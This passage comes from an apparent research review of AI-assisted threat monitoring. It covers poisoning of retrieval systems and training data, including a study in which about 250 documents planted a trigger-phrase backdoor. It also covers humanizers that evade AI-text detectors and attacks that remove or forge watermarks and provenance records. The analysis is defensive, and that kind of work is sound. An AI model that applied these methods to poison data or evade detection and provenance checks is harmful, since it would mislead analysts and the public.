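The evidence on agents is mixed. In Zou and colleagues' test, the agent was the hardest system to fool, perhaps because it searched in its own words, which the planted texts matched less closely. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *AuthRank* that agents are more exposed, because a false document found early can steer every later search. Zou and colleagues tested an early agent on a fixed collection, so their result is weak evidence of how a current agent would perform on the live web. Propagandists have planted websites where live chatbots can find them, and later measurements cover those sites.

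A monitor's questions are easier to guess than those in these quizzes, since a threat feed searches every day for new flaws in widely used products. Its answers are also newer, so there may be few genuine documents to compete with a planted one.

### Defences, and the conditions they need

Zou and colleagues first tried simple defences. They reworded each question before the search, so that planted texts written to match it might not be retrieved. This lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. They also tested whether planted texts could be detected by high perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Catching most of the planted texts meant flagging a large share of genuine ones too, because GPT-4 had written the planted texts and they read normally.

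RobustRAG, as Jia and colleagues describe it, limits the effect of a false document by having the model answer from each document separately and then combining the answers. If one of ten documents is false, it can spoil only one of ten answers. This protects well against a single planted text, but it can't help when all five fetched texts are false, as they nearly always were in Zou and colleagues' main test.

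TrustRAG targets that heavier attack. It groups texts by similarity to find the planted ones, which tend to resemble one another because they all support the same false answer. A single planted text forms no group, so the one-document attack should go undetected. Genuine reports of the same event also resemble one another, so a grouping defence could mistake them for an attack, including the sets of three similar tweets that Reuters Tracer treated as the sign of an event.

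A system can also fetch more documents, so that genuine ones outnumber the planted ones. Zou and colleagues found that attacks succeed less often as the system fetches more texts, which supports this defence. It works only if genuine documents exist, and they may not in the first hours of an event.

Genuine sources can also disagree. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested general and security-specialised models on threat analysis without planting any false material. Contradictory sources contributed to failures in about 36% of cases for general models and 26% for security agents. In one example, an agent blamed the same incident on two different criminal groups because its feeds disagreed. Failure to handle threats unlike those the models had seen before was present in 34% and 31% of cases, respectively. A defence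 that trusts the majority of documents therefore relies on sources that often conflict even without an attack. Meng and colleagues found that filtering the fetched material and constraining the models' reasoning reduced these failures.

### Scoring sources by who cites them

AuthRank scores a document by its standing among other documents, rather than by whether its content looks false. Jia and colleagues borrowed the idea from PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them.

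Threat reports seldom cite one another explicitly, so a language model infers the links. It compares pairs of documents on similar topics and gives each pair a weight from 0 to 1 for how much the later document continues the earlier one's discussion. The later document then counts as citing the earlier one. A document's score is a small base amount, the same for every document, plus 85% of the shares it receives from documents that cite it. Each citing document divides its own score among the documents it cites, in proportion to the weights. For example, if a report with a score of 0.04 cites one document with weight 0.6 and another with weight 0.2, the first document's score gains 85% of three-quarters of 0.04, or about 0.026.

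Once a document passes a set age, the system lowers its score by 1% of the original for each further month. It then adds the average score of the author's earlier documents and rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1. When someone asks a question, the system uses similarity to retrieve twice as many documents as it needs, then keeps the half with the highest scores. The system also gives the model the scores and instructs it to favour high-ranking sources.

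On a version of MS MARCO with one to five planted texts per question, AuthRank raised accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. The dataset doesn't list authors or dates, so AuthRank could use only its citation score.

Jia and colleagues then built a collection of about 300 excerpts from threat reports, news and Wikipedia, and asked five questions about known hacking groups. For each question they planted ten false passages, such as ones placing the Russian group Cozy Bear in China. Four of the five answers were correct. In those cases the best genuine source scored between 0.85 and 0.94, and the best planted one between 0.25 and 0.33. A language model probably learned in training that Cozy Bear is Russian, so the scores may not fully explain the correct answers.

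The fifth question asked about the purpose of Scattered Spider, a criminal group that the planted texts presented as a company's own security testers. The search fetched only planted texts, so re-ranking had no genuine texts to move up. All the scores were low and the model declined to answer. Jia and colleagues consider that the right response. It avoided a false alert, but a monitor would still have missed the true answer, which was in the collection.

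In a further test imitating an attacker preparing a campaign, a fictional company blog declared a web domain harmless before anyone else had written about it. Without AuthRank, the model relied on this one document and said the domain was benign. With AuthRank, it replied that it had no reliable information. This is an improvement, since a security team that believed the domain was benign might have switched off its alerts for it.

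The same mechanism also penalises honest newcomers. Only later documents can cite earlier ones, so a new report has no citations, and if its author is also new it gets almost no score. The first warning of a real threat can therefore score as low as the attacker's blog. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but didn't measure how often their system suppresses genuine new reports, which is the most important number for a monitor meant to notice new things.

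They also assume that the attacker writes texts to match the question and doesn't know about AuthRank. An attacker who knew about it could impersonate a respected author or publish a series of texts that build on one another, each raising the score of the ones before it. This is the Sybil problem again, with documents in place of accounts. Jia and colleagues suggest starting from a small set of verified authors, which would bring back the central authority that Douceur thought necessary.

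### Poisoning what a model learns

An attacker can also target a model's training data. In threat feeds, the obvious route is through the analysts, because some systems retrain their filter on the alerts that analysts confirm. Shafee and colleagues simulated this with 9,402 fakes that had fooled both the classifier and their three analysts. They labelled the fakes as genuine security reports and added them to the classifier's training data over seven rounds.

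F1, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.93 after 500 fakes to 0.90 after 4,500, but it was 0.57 after all 9,402. By then recall had dropped from 0.93 to 0.49, and nearly half of the texts labelled as security reports were fake. The simulation favoured the attacker, because the analysts knew that the texts were fake and judged only whether they looked like security reports. An analyst at work would also ask whether the threat existed. A team would probably notice before it had confirmed thousands of imaginary threats, although one that rarely checks might not.

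General language models learn from text and images gathered across the web, which gives outsiders other ways to poison them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined large image datasets that exist as lists of web addresses. Some of the domains had expired, and anyone who bought them could change what later users downloaded. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost an estimated $60. The paper also examined Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots that many developers use. A false edit made just before a snapshot remains in it even if volunteers revert the edit minutes later. By a conservative estimate, an attacker could have altered 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents this way.

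Carlini and colleagues didn't poison anything, and they warned the datasets' maintainers. One remedy is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each file so that users can reject files that have changed. This doesn't help if a file was false from the start.

In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor was a hidden behaviour that made a model produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. Using 100 documents did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text. Many researchers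 had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

The experiment didn't test false facts, which are probably harder to plant. The trigger phrase hardly appears in ordinary text, so the planted documents had little competition. A false claim about a well-known company or war competes with every true document on the subject, and the number of those grows with the training data. An obscure subject with few true documents might be easier to corrupt, but the result on gibberish doesn't show how many planted documents that would take. The models were also small by current standards.

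False facts in training data matter less to a monitor than to a chatbot, because most events a monitor looks for happen after training ends. A backdoor could matter more, because if a trigger phrase made a model produce nonsense, an attacker could put the phrase in a post and the pipeline might fail to summarise it. TIBlender's use of judge models from two companies offers some protection, but perhaps less if both companies trained on the same web pages.

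### Agents that nobody has attacked

Language models make plenty of mistakes in this work even without an attacker. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the daily workflow of Microsoft's threat analysts, including 488 articles that experts had sorted by importance. The models found most of the articles worth pursuing but also accepted many that weren't. Two of the models were GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are well behind current ones, and the other two had extra training on threat reports.

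Such results depend heavily on the choice of test. In a July 2026 review of 74 studies, Palmieri and colleagues contrast this finding with a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, a format unlike analysts' actual work, in which GPT-4o scored 91% and 30 human experts averaged 72%. The review also found that more than 20 studies name invented output as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced it. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce.

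Researchers tested the agents only under benign conditions, although the same literature describes attacks on most of the things those agents do. The reviewers chose their studies by expert judgement and accept that another search might find a different set, but almost all the attacks in this section come from research on individual components, namely a classifier, a document search or a knowledge graph. These studies did not measure how a complete agent, with its outside lookups and second opinions, would fare under attack.

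Known attacks on working threat feeds are also scarce. Shafee and colleagues note that organisations rarely disclose such incidents. In their clearest examples, criminals announce large data breaches that turn out to be invented or recycled, and news outlets and threat feeds sometimes repeat the claims before anyone has checked them.

Palmieri and colleagues recommend that models handle collection and sorting while analysts remain responsible for verification. The experiments on expert readers suggest that analysts can do this only if they have the time and tools to check a report's claims against evidence its author doesn't control, because analysts who only read a report do no better than chance at spotting a fake.

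## Tests of detectors on generated text, images and video

The threat analysts in the last section did no better than chance by reading alone. Detection software now does far better on ordinary prose when the only question is whether a model wrote it, but it still makes many mistakes on the photographs and videos that circulate during wars and elections.

### How detectors work

Most commercial text detectors are neural-network classifiers trained on large numbers of texts labelled as human or generated. The classifier gives each new text a score from 0 to 1, and the user treats any text above a chosen threshold as AI-written. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more generated text missed. Pangram, a company whose detector appears in most recent tests, also looks for human texts that its classifier wrongly flags and trains it further on those.

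Other detectors apply a statistical test, using a language model to calculate how probable each word is given the words before it. Generated text tends to be more predictable than human text. GPTZero, a rival of Pangram, measures both how predictable the text is and how much that varies from one part to another, according to the research group Epoch AI. Simple versions of the test have become less reliable. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) compared five detectors on human text and on rewrites by current models. Two of them relied on word probabilities, and neither reached an AUROC of 0.8.

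Some image detectors look for regular relations between neighbouring pixels, which arise because a generator typically enlarges a coarse grid of numbers into a full picture. Others have a generator rebuild the image and measure the error, because generators tend to rebuild AI images more faithfully than photographs. A detector can also check whether an image lacks a camera's traces, such as the faint noise pattern that the sensor leaves on every photograph. Social media sites resize and compress uploads, which weakens the traces of both generators and cameras.

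### Error rates on text

RAID, a 2024 collection by Dugan and colleagues, was an earlier standard test. It contains human-written abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles, and text from models that are now old. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts from RAID. The researchers suspected that text from newer models would be harder to detect, so they generated some with recent models, and both detectors flagged all of it.

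Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and on counterparts to each written by four models. The human passages came from novels, news, blogs, CVs and two kinds of review. Pangram wrongly flagged under 1% of the human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of the generated ones. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged up to 2.4% and missed up to 7%. An open classifier trained on text from GPT-2 wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on genre.

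Jabarian and Imas tuned each detector's threshold on the same passages they used to test it. At a common threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, compared with 4% or less after tuning. A monitoring team could tune a detector this way only if it had a labelled sample of its own feed.

Social media posts are also much shorter than news articles. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% and GPTZero's 3.3%. Pangram caught nearly all the short generated reviews and blog posts, but it missed 22% of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4, and GPTZero missed 44%. The two news figures come from a very small sample, apparently nine passages, so the miss rate for short news, the genre closest to a monitor's work, is still unknown.

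For short product reviews, Pangram's error rates imply a total variation distance of about 0.97 between human and generated text, which puts the theoretical ceiling on AUROC very close to 1. The ceiling therefore hardly limited detection of undisguised text, even in very short passages.

Epoch AI tested whether AI-generated text can evade detectors by imitating an author's style. Its researchers collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, all written before 2022. Three frontier models then wrote passages on similar topics, once from a plain prompt and once from a prompt with five samples of an author's work and an instruction to imitate the style. The researchers used the detector versions available in June 2026.

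| Detector | Human text flagged | Plain AI text missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Threat reports are also formal and factual, so generated ones may be about as hard to detect. A detector with a zero in the second column may still produce false positives, because one with a true false positive rate of 0.6% would get through 495 human passages without an error about one time in twenty. At that rate, 100,000 irrelevant posts would produce 600 false alarms.

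Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave general-purpose models one document at a time and asked who wrote it, with no tools or web access. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully generated documents. Of 9,687 human documents in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. (One of the researchers works at Pangram.) The ability is recent. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly judged who wrote the prose 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time.

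These documents averaged 751 words. Desai and colleagues left other languages out of the false positive count because they suspected that some of the text had been machine-translated. Monitors read many languages, however, and in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), Originality.ai had a false positive rate of 8%.

Cost is another obstacle. Pangram's list price is five cents per 100 words. At 30 words a post, checking the roughly 28,000 posts TIBlender collected each day would cost about $420, more than ten times what the whole system cost to run.

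### Rewritten and lightly edited text

Tests of detectors on deliberately disguised text have given conflicting results. Jabarian and Imas ran generated passages through StealthGPT, a commercial "humanizer" that rewrites text to get past detectors. GPTZero then missed about half or more in most genres and Originality.ai missed up to 21%, but Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero each missed over 96% of generated abstracts after a humanizing rewrite. The two tests covered different kinds of text, and a classifier can learn to recognize the output of rewriting tools its developers have studied while missing that of others. The second result matters more for monitoring because an attacker can try several tools and keep whichever works.

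Ordinary rewriting has a smaller effect. *ARB* (2026) describes a test in which translating, summarising or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers lowered the accuracy of trained classifiers by 12 to 13 points. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), AI text lightly rewritten by a small model was at least as easy for every detector to identify as before, probably because the small model added patterns of its own. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that commercial detectors rate text from models without chat tuning (the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) as mostly human.

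Detectors can also flag people who use AI honestly. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports no false positives on abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but after light AI editing of human-written abstracts, Pangram flagged 64–80% and GPTZero 38–49%. Whether those flags are errors depends on how AI text is defined. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including the lightest edits in one test set, which changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram requires a minimum amount of editing before it counts text as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT, but higher rates when a verdict of "mixed" counted as AI.

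A monitor that discards flagged posts would therefore lose some honest witnesses, as in the earlier example. *Humanized but Still True?* points out that a rewriting tool can alter a number or drop a name while leaving the rest of the meaning intact, so the monitor might also have reason to distrust some posts that a model had tidied.

### Images and video from real circulation

Image and video detectors used to score almost perfectly on laboratory collections. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 1,975 images and 45 hours of video that social media users and users of a free checking service, many of them journalists, had flagged as suspicious during 2024. The open-source detectors' AUROC was 45% lower for images and 50% lower for video than on their original test sets, which left most of them close to guessing. The best commercial tools correctly classified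 82% of images and 78% of videos. The best image tool was right about 99% of the images it flagged as fake, but it caught only 71% of the fakes.

Some of the open-source tools' shortfall came from how they were set up. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) raised one simple open method's score from 63% to 81% on the same images.

Chandra and colleagues kept only images and videos that showed realistic human faces. This excludes satellite images and many pictures of burning buildings, so the scores can't be applied to a conflict map or a tracker of data centres. Other results suggest that such material would be harder for detectors. Even after further training on part of the collection, video detectors were 35% less accurate when the manipulation was outside the face, and captions on images lowered accuracy by 9%.

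*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes, mostly American. Most of the items were fake, so always answering "fake" would have been right for about 86% of the images and 82% of the videos. Four of the nine commercial tools tested on images were more accurate than that, but none of the three tested on video were.

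Accuracy on a collection made up mostly of fakes can rank the tools in the wrong order for monitoring. Reality Defender had the highest accuracy on images, 93.5%. The published rates work out to 11 misses among about 200 fakes and 4 false alarms among 32 real images. Is It AI scored 89.6% because it missed 24 fakes, but it flagged none of the real images. It would be more useful in a feed where nearly every photograph is real, if the difference in false alarms held up on a larger set of real images.

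*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these collections, includes scenes without faces. Yu, Zhang and colleagues followed news events and fact-checks to find 600 AI-made or AI-edited images, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested ten conventional image detectors, six chat-style models trained for forensic work and eight general-purpose models.

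| Group | AI images caught | Real photographs flagged | Average of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional detectors | 28% | 12% | 58% |
| Forensic chat models | 39% | 18% | 60% |
| General-purpose models | 52% | 6% | 73% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 60% | 1.6% | 79% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column. One conventional detector scored 61% here, though it averaged 95% on eight earlier collections. Current systems may do better, because there are newer general models than these and Yu and colleagues ran the ones they tested with little or no reasoning.

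Small edits were the hardest to detect. In one case, somebody edited two parked vehicles out of a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original and rejected the edited version. Most systems accepted both pictures in 17 of 20 such pairs.

General models also use knowledge of the event. The Chinese model Kimi K3 flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. GPT-5.6 accepted the picture as real because the light and terrain looked right. Knowledge of the event will help little in its first hour, when a monitor needs it most.

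Cropping a post down to its picture raised conventional detectors' detection rate for AI images by 5 points and lowered general models' rate by 13 points. On 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and the text of the claim, the general models' rate fell by 45 points. A pipeline that uses general models should therefore send them the whole post, though a forger can write a caption that helps the forgery.

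Studies disagree about compression. Lin and colleagues blurred, compressed and rotated their files and found that most detectors' scores hardly changed, perhaps because social media sites had already degraded the files. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested their company BitMind's image detector on a different collection. Its AUROC fell from 0.94 on original images to 0.86 after JPEG compression and 0.80 after shrinking. A screenshot often changes both size and compression, so a picture that has passed through several phones is probably harder to judge than the original upload.

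### People and chatbots as judges

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) that people who often use ChatGPT for writing are accurate and robust detectors of generated text. Familiarity with how models write may help more than knowledge of the subject, which would fit the threat analysts' poor results. Jabarian and Imas note that expert readers can't keep up with the volume of text that needs screening.

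For images and video, Chandra and colleagues cite research finding that people can no longer tell AI media from real media by looking. Their own seven labellers did much better. When the team's leader checked a sample of their work, real-versus-fake disagreements came to 2% for video and zero for images. But the labellers also searched for the original source, read fact-checks and excluded anything they couldn't settle, an option that a newsroom with one disputed video doesn't have.

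Experts can also disagree after careful work. The Reuters Institute article *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, by staff of the human rights group WITNESS, describes a video of an Israeli strike in Iran in June 2025. Investigators matched the buildings to a real street and judged the footage genuine, but specialists using detection tools found local blurring and an odd blast pattern that suggested AI editing. The dispute concerned only the footage, since the strike itself was well documented.

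Chatbots have done poorly at identifying the origins of photographs. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked seven of them for the location, date and source of pictures by professional photojournalists. Puzhakkal (2025), in *OSINT Pulse*, reports that only 14 of 280 answers were completely right. The photographs were real, so the test measured research skills, not the detection of fakes.

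WITNESS staff generated a night-time "CCTV" clip of the Gaza border. ChatGPT suggested two crossings as its location and did not identify the clip as artificial. ChatGPT and Gemini both treated a generated image of Times Square as genuine and described its landmarks. The wording of the question also affected Gemini's answers. It correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when asked neutrally, but placed it in Los Angeles when the question suggested the Los Angeles fires.

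These few examples from late 2025 were chosen to show failures, so they don't provide an error rate. Later models gave better results on Yu and colleagues' neutral question of whether content was real or fake. But a pipeline that passes on a post's own claim for a model to confirm uses a leading question instead.

### Why a score expires

A detector's score applies to the generators, editing and kind of material used in the test. Developers train detectors on existing generators, and forgers then move to new ones or find a rewriting tool that evades detection. Lin and colleagues tested three detectors from a US military research programme that had ended some time before. On political images, none had an AUROC above 0.57.

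Regular retraining helps detectors. Miyachi and Uys compared successive versions of BitMind's image detector on material from generators that the oldest version had never seen, and AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.90. BitMind was reporting on its own product, but it also published weak results. On the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos, the detector caught 24% of the fakes when the threshold was set to flag 1% of real videos.

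Researchers can measure false positives on writing from before ChatGPT, which is certainly human, and new generators don't change those texts. The rate of missed fakes, however, can change because it depends on what forgers do next, and nobody can measure it on live material because nobody knows which items are fake. The false positive rate is also uncertain for recent writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 15% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 9%, but some of those scientists surely did use AI, so these figures aren't false positive rates. Jabarian and Imas recommend routine public audits, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

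### Millions of items or one

Detectors are most useful for estimating how much of a large collection is generated. Suppose a detector flags 10% of a million articles, and in tests it flagged 0.5% of human articles and 90% of generated ones. Correcting for false positives and misses gives an estimated generated share of 10.6%. If disguising the text had cut the catch rate to 60%, the true share would be 16%. Because the false positive rate is low, the 10% figure is close to a minimum even when the number of misses is unknown. Later measurements of the share of generated text on news sites and in other sources use this reasoning.

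A detector's verdict on one disputed item is much weaker evidence than an estimate across many items. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI. GPTZero labelled 108 of those 500 as human. This disagreement would matter less for a national estimate than for a reporter whose article was among the 108.

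For images too, a flag is much stronger evidence than a pass. Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 60% of the AI images in Yu and colleagues' collection and 1.6% of the real ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by about 38. If one picture in a hundred is fake, a flagged picture still has only about a 28% chance of being fake. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.4, so a picture that was equally likely to be real or fake before the test still has a 29% chance of being fake after a pass.

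Those figures assume that the disputed picture resembles the ones in the collection, but pictures become disputed partly because they are hard to judge.

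## Tests of watermarks and provenance records

Companies can mark material when they generate or record it, using watermarks in the content and provenance records, which are signed data attached to a file. These marks can make a disputed item easier to judge than with a detector alone. Both methods usually work better on an untouched file than on the copies monitors collect, which others may have cropped, compressed or reposted.

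### How a text watermark works

Google marks the answers of its Gemini chatbot with a system called SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in Nature. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one at random. SynthID-Text leaves the probabilities alone and changes the draw:

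1. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to get a seed, a number that looks random to anyone without the key.
2. The seed gives each token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1, separately for each round of a small tournament.
3. The software draws candidates using the model's own probabilities, for example eight candidates for three rounds, and pairs them off. The token with the higher number wins each pair, with ties broken at random. The final winner becomes the next token.

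Someone with the key can check a text without the model by recalculating all the 0s and 1s and averaging them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Readers don't seem to notice the mark. Google compared about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini answers, and the share that users rated good differed by 0.01%, well within chance.

The watermark depends on the model having a choice of words. In a simplified tournament with one round, two candidate tokens are each scored 0 or 1, and the higher score wins. If the candidates are different tokens, the winner scores 1 three times in four, so the average rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If they are the same token, the average stays at 0.5. When the candidates match half the time, watermarked text averages 0.625, and a test that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked text needs about 87 tokens for an even chance of detecting the watermark.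 When they match nine times in ten, the average is only 0.525 and the test needs about 2,200 tokens. Google's version uses 30 rounds and gets more evidence from each token, but it has the same weakness when only one word is likely.

Short factual posts therefore carry little of the mark, because they have few tokens and little freedom in choosing them. Translations also carry little of it, because the original fixes most of the wording. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) describes a method that made detection of marked translations nearly perfect, but it lowered a standard quality score by about six points and produced awkward wording. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, calls factual answers and code "fundamentally unwatermarkable". The translation result suggests that claim is too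 strong, but few companies would accept that loss of quality in a commercial product.

### What paraphrasing does to it

Tamim and Khan (2026) tested an open-source version of SynthID-Text in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*. Before any editing, the detector recognised only 6 of 30 marked texts and returned "uncertain" for the other 24. A small language model then paraphrased the texts, and the mark disappeared from 58 of the 59 usable paraphrases of the six recognised texts. Because those paraphrases came from only six texts, the sample is smaller than it looks. The detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%).

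Google's own detector may do better. Tamim and Khan cite WaterPark, a larger test by Liang and colleagues, in which the detection rate for SynthID-Text was 99.8% on clean text and 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. One pass through ChatGPT reduced the detection rate to below 30% for all ten methods tested. The two studies report very different rates on clean text, probably because they used different models, texts and thresholds, but both found that paraphrasing makes detection much less reliable. Dathathri and colleagues also list paraphrasing as a limitation. An attacker therefore doesn't need, in practice, the long series of edits in Zhang and colleagues' impossibility theorem.

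Text watermarks are currently almost useless for monitoring written posts. Checking Gemini's watermark requires Google's key. None of the public checking tools that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reviewed after the summer accepted plain text.

### Image watermarks and the tools that read them

An image watermark is a set of small changes to the pixels that software can read but people can't see. SynthID's image version adds these changes to the finished picture. Other systems build the mark into the generator or into the random noise that a picture starts from. The mark often encodes a reference number for looking up a fuller record.

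Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos with its SynthID watermark by May 2026, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images the same month, and Massin (2026), a Google executive, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as other partners. Meta uses its own watermark.

Anyone can ask the Gemini app whether Google's AI made a picture. According to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, the app looks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning". An answer may therefore mix a watermark reading with a chatbot's guess, and a pipeline should treat the two very differently. OpenAI's checker reports separately whether it found a SynthID mark or a provenance record. Software can also call it through an API, which makes it more practical for automated monitoring.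 *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) points out that Google's checks return a yes or no without a confidence value, so a monitor can't choose its own balance between misses and false alarms.

Each company's checker covers only some generators, and many companies have no checker. In August 2026 the news site Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 companies that offer AI generators. Seven had no dedicated public checker. Among the other six, only one company's checker recognised all the test images from its own generator.

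Ordinary handling can also hide a mark. The EBU found that Google's checker missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made image, and it cites a July Reuters test in which Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped.

Deliberate removal works even better. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed SynthID from all 20 images tested while keeping the picture quality high. With so few images, the result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%, but that would still be enough for a forger. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) cite the winning entry in a 2024 removal contest, which removed marks almost perfectly with little damage. They expect nation-state attackers to be able to defeat every kind of mark they studied.

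### AI marks on authentic pictures

Attackers can remove the watermark from an AI-generated image or forge one on a real photograph. Forgery may be worse for war crimes monitors, because it gives the accused a technical reason to call real evidence fake. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) surveys attacks that transfer a watermark from a generated image to a clean one, at least one of which needs only a single marked image.

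*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes a trade-off that Pang and colleagues identified, in which robust text watermarks are easier to forge. A watermark that survives small edits will also survive a small edit that makes a true sentence false, and the false sentence will then appear to come from the watermarked model.

An attacker may be able to discredit an authentic photograph without forging anything. In a scenario by Young and colleagues, someone uploads such a photograph to an AI editor and makes a trivial change, and the editor correctly marks the result as modified with AI. A simple checker then shows only that AI was involved, and a viewer may conclude that the whole scene is invented. A fuller record would show the original picture and the part that changed. Honest witnesses can cause the same confusion by using an AI tool to brighten a dark photograph.

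Young and colleagues therefore advise against showing low-confidence results to the public and would reserve them for forensic investigators. Monitors should be equally careful about discarding marked images. A SynthID reading is good evidence that a company's tool produced or changed a picture, but a person still has to find out what changed.

### What a provenance record proves

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. C2PA (2025) defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content. Its records, which it calls Content Credentials, work like this:

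1. A camera, an editing program or an AI generator writes statements about the file, such as what made it and when.
2. It calculates a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the bytes it covers.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private cryptographic key. A certificate links the key to a company or product.
4. A checker later tests whether the signature is valid, whether the certificate is on a list of trusted signers, and whether the file still matches the hash.

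If all three tests succeed, someone with access to the key signed those statements, and nobody has changed the protected part of the file since. The signature doesn't prove the statements are true. A camera will sign a picture of a staged explosion just as it would sign a picture of a real one.

The record is also easy to lose because it is attached to the file and is not part of the picture. In January 2025, the NSA and partner agencies described a "durable" version that adds a watermark and a fingerprint, which is a code calculated from the picture's general appearance. If the record is lost, a checker can use either one to find a stored copy.

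To find out how far this layering helps, Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results from the record, the watermark and the fingerprint, and found that 20 gave high confidence in where a file came from. All 20 required the file to match the signed hash exactly, using either the attached record or a stored one that the watermark pointed to. If a social network compresses a picture, the watermark may still lead to the record, but the hash will no longer match. Many of the copies that monitors collect are therefore likely to give only low-confidence results.

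### Failures in the signing system

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), tested the C2PA specifications and the products that use them. The team, which included a researcher from the NSA, found several ways for a valid-looking record to mislead:

- **Revoked keys:** A photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that a Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later Adobe's checker still reported the signature as valid, while another approved checker called it invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
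- **Dates:** The researchers replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and checkers displayed the new date without a warning.
- **Places:** Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the GPS location outside the protected part of the file, so that owners can remove it for privacy. The researchers inserted a false location, and an approved checker displayed it.
- **Age:** An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

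Conflict maps depend on accurate dates and places, because a real photograph with the wrong date can create a false event. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence.

The Microsoft report is more hopeful, perhaps partly because Microsoft co-founded C2PA, but it claims high confidence only for files that a company generates and signs in a well-protected data centre. It says that conventional offline cameras can't reach that standard. Both teams want checkers to use up-to-date information about compromised signers, so that files signed with a stolen key don't pass.

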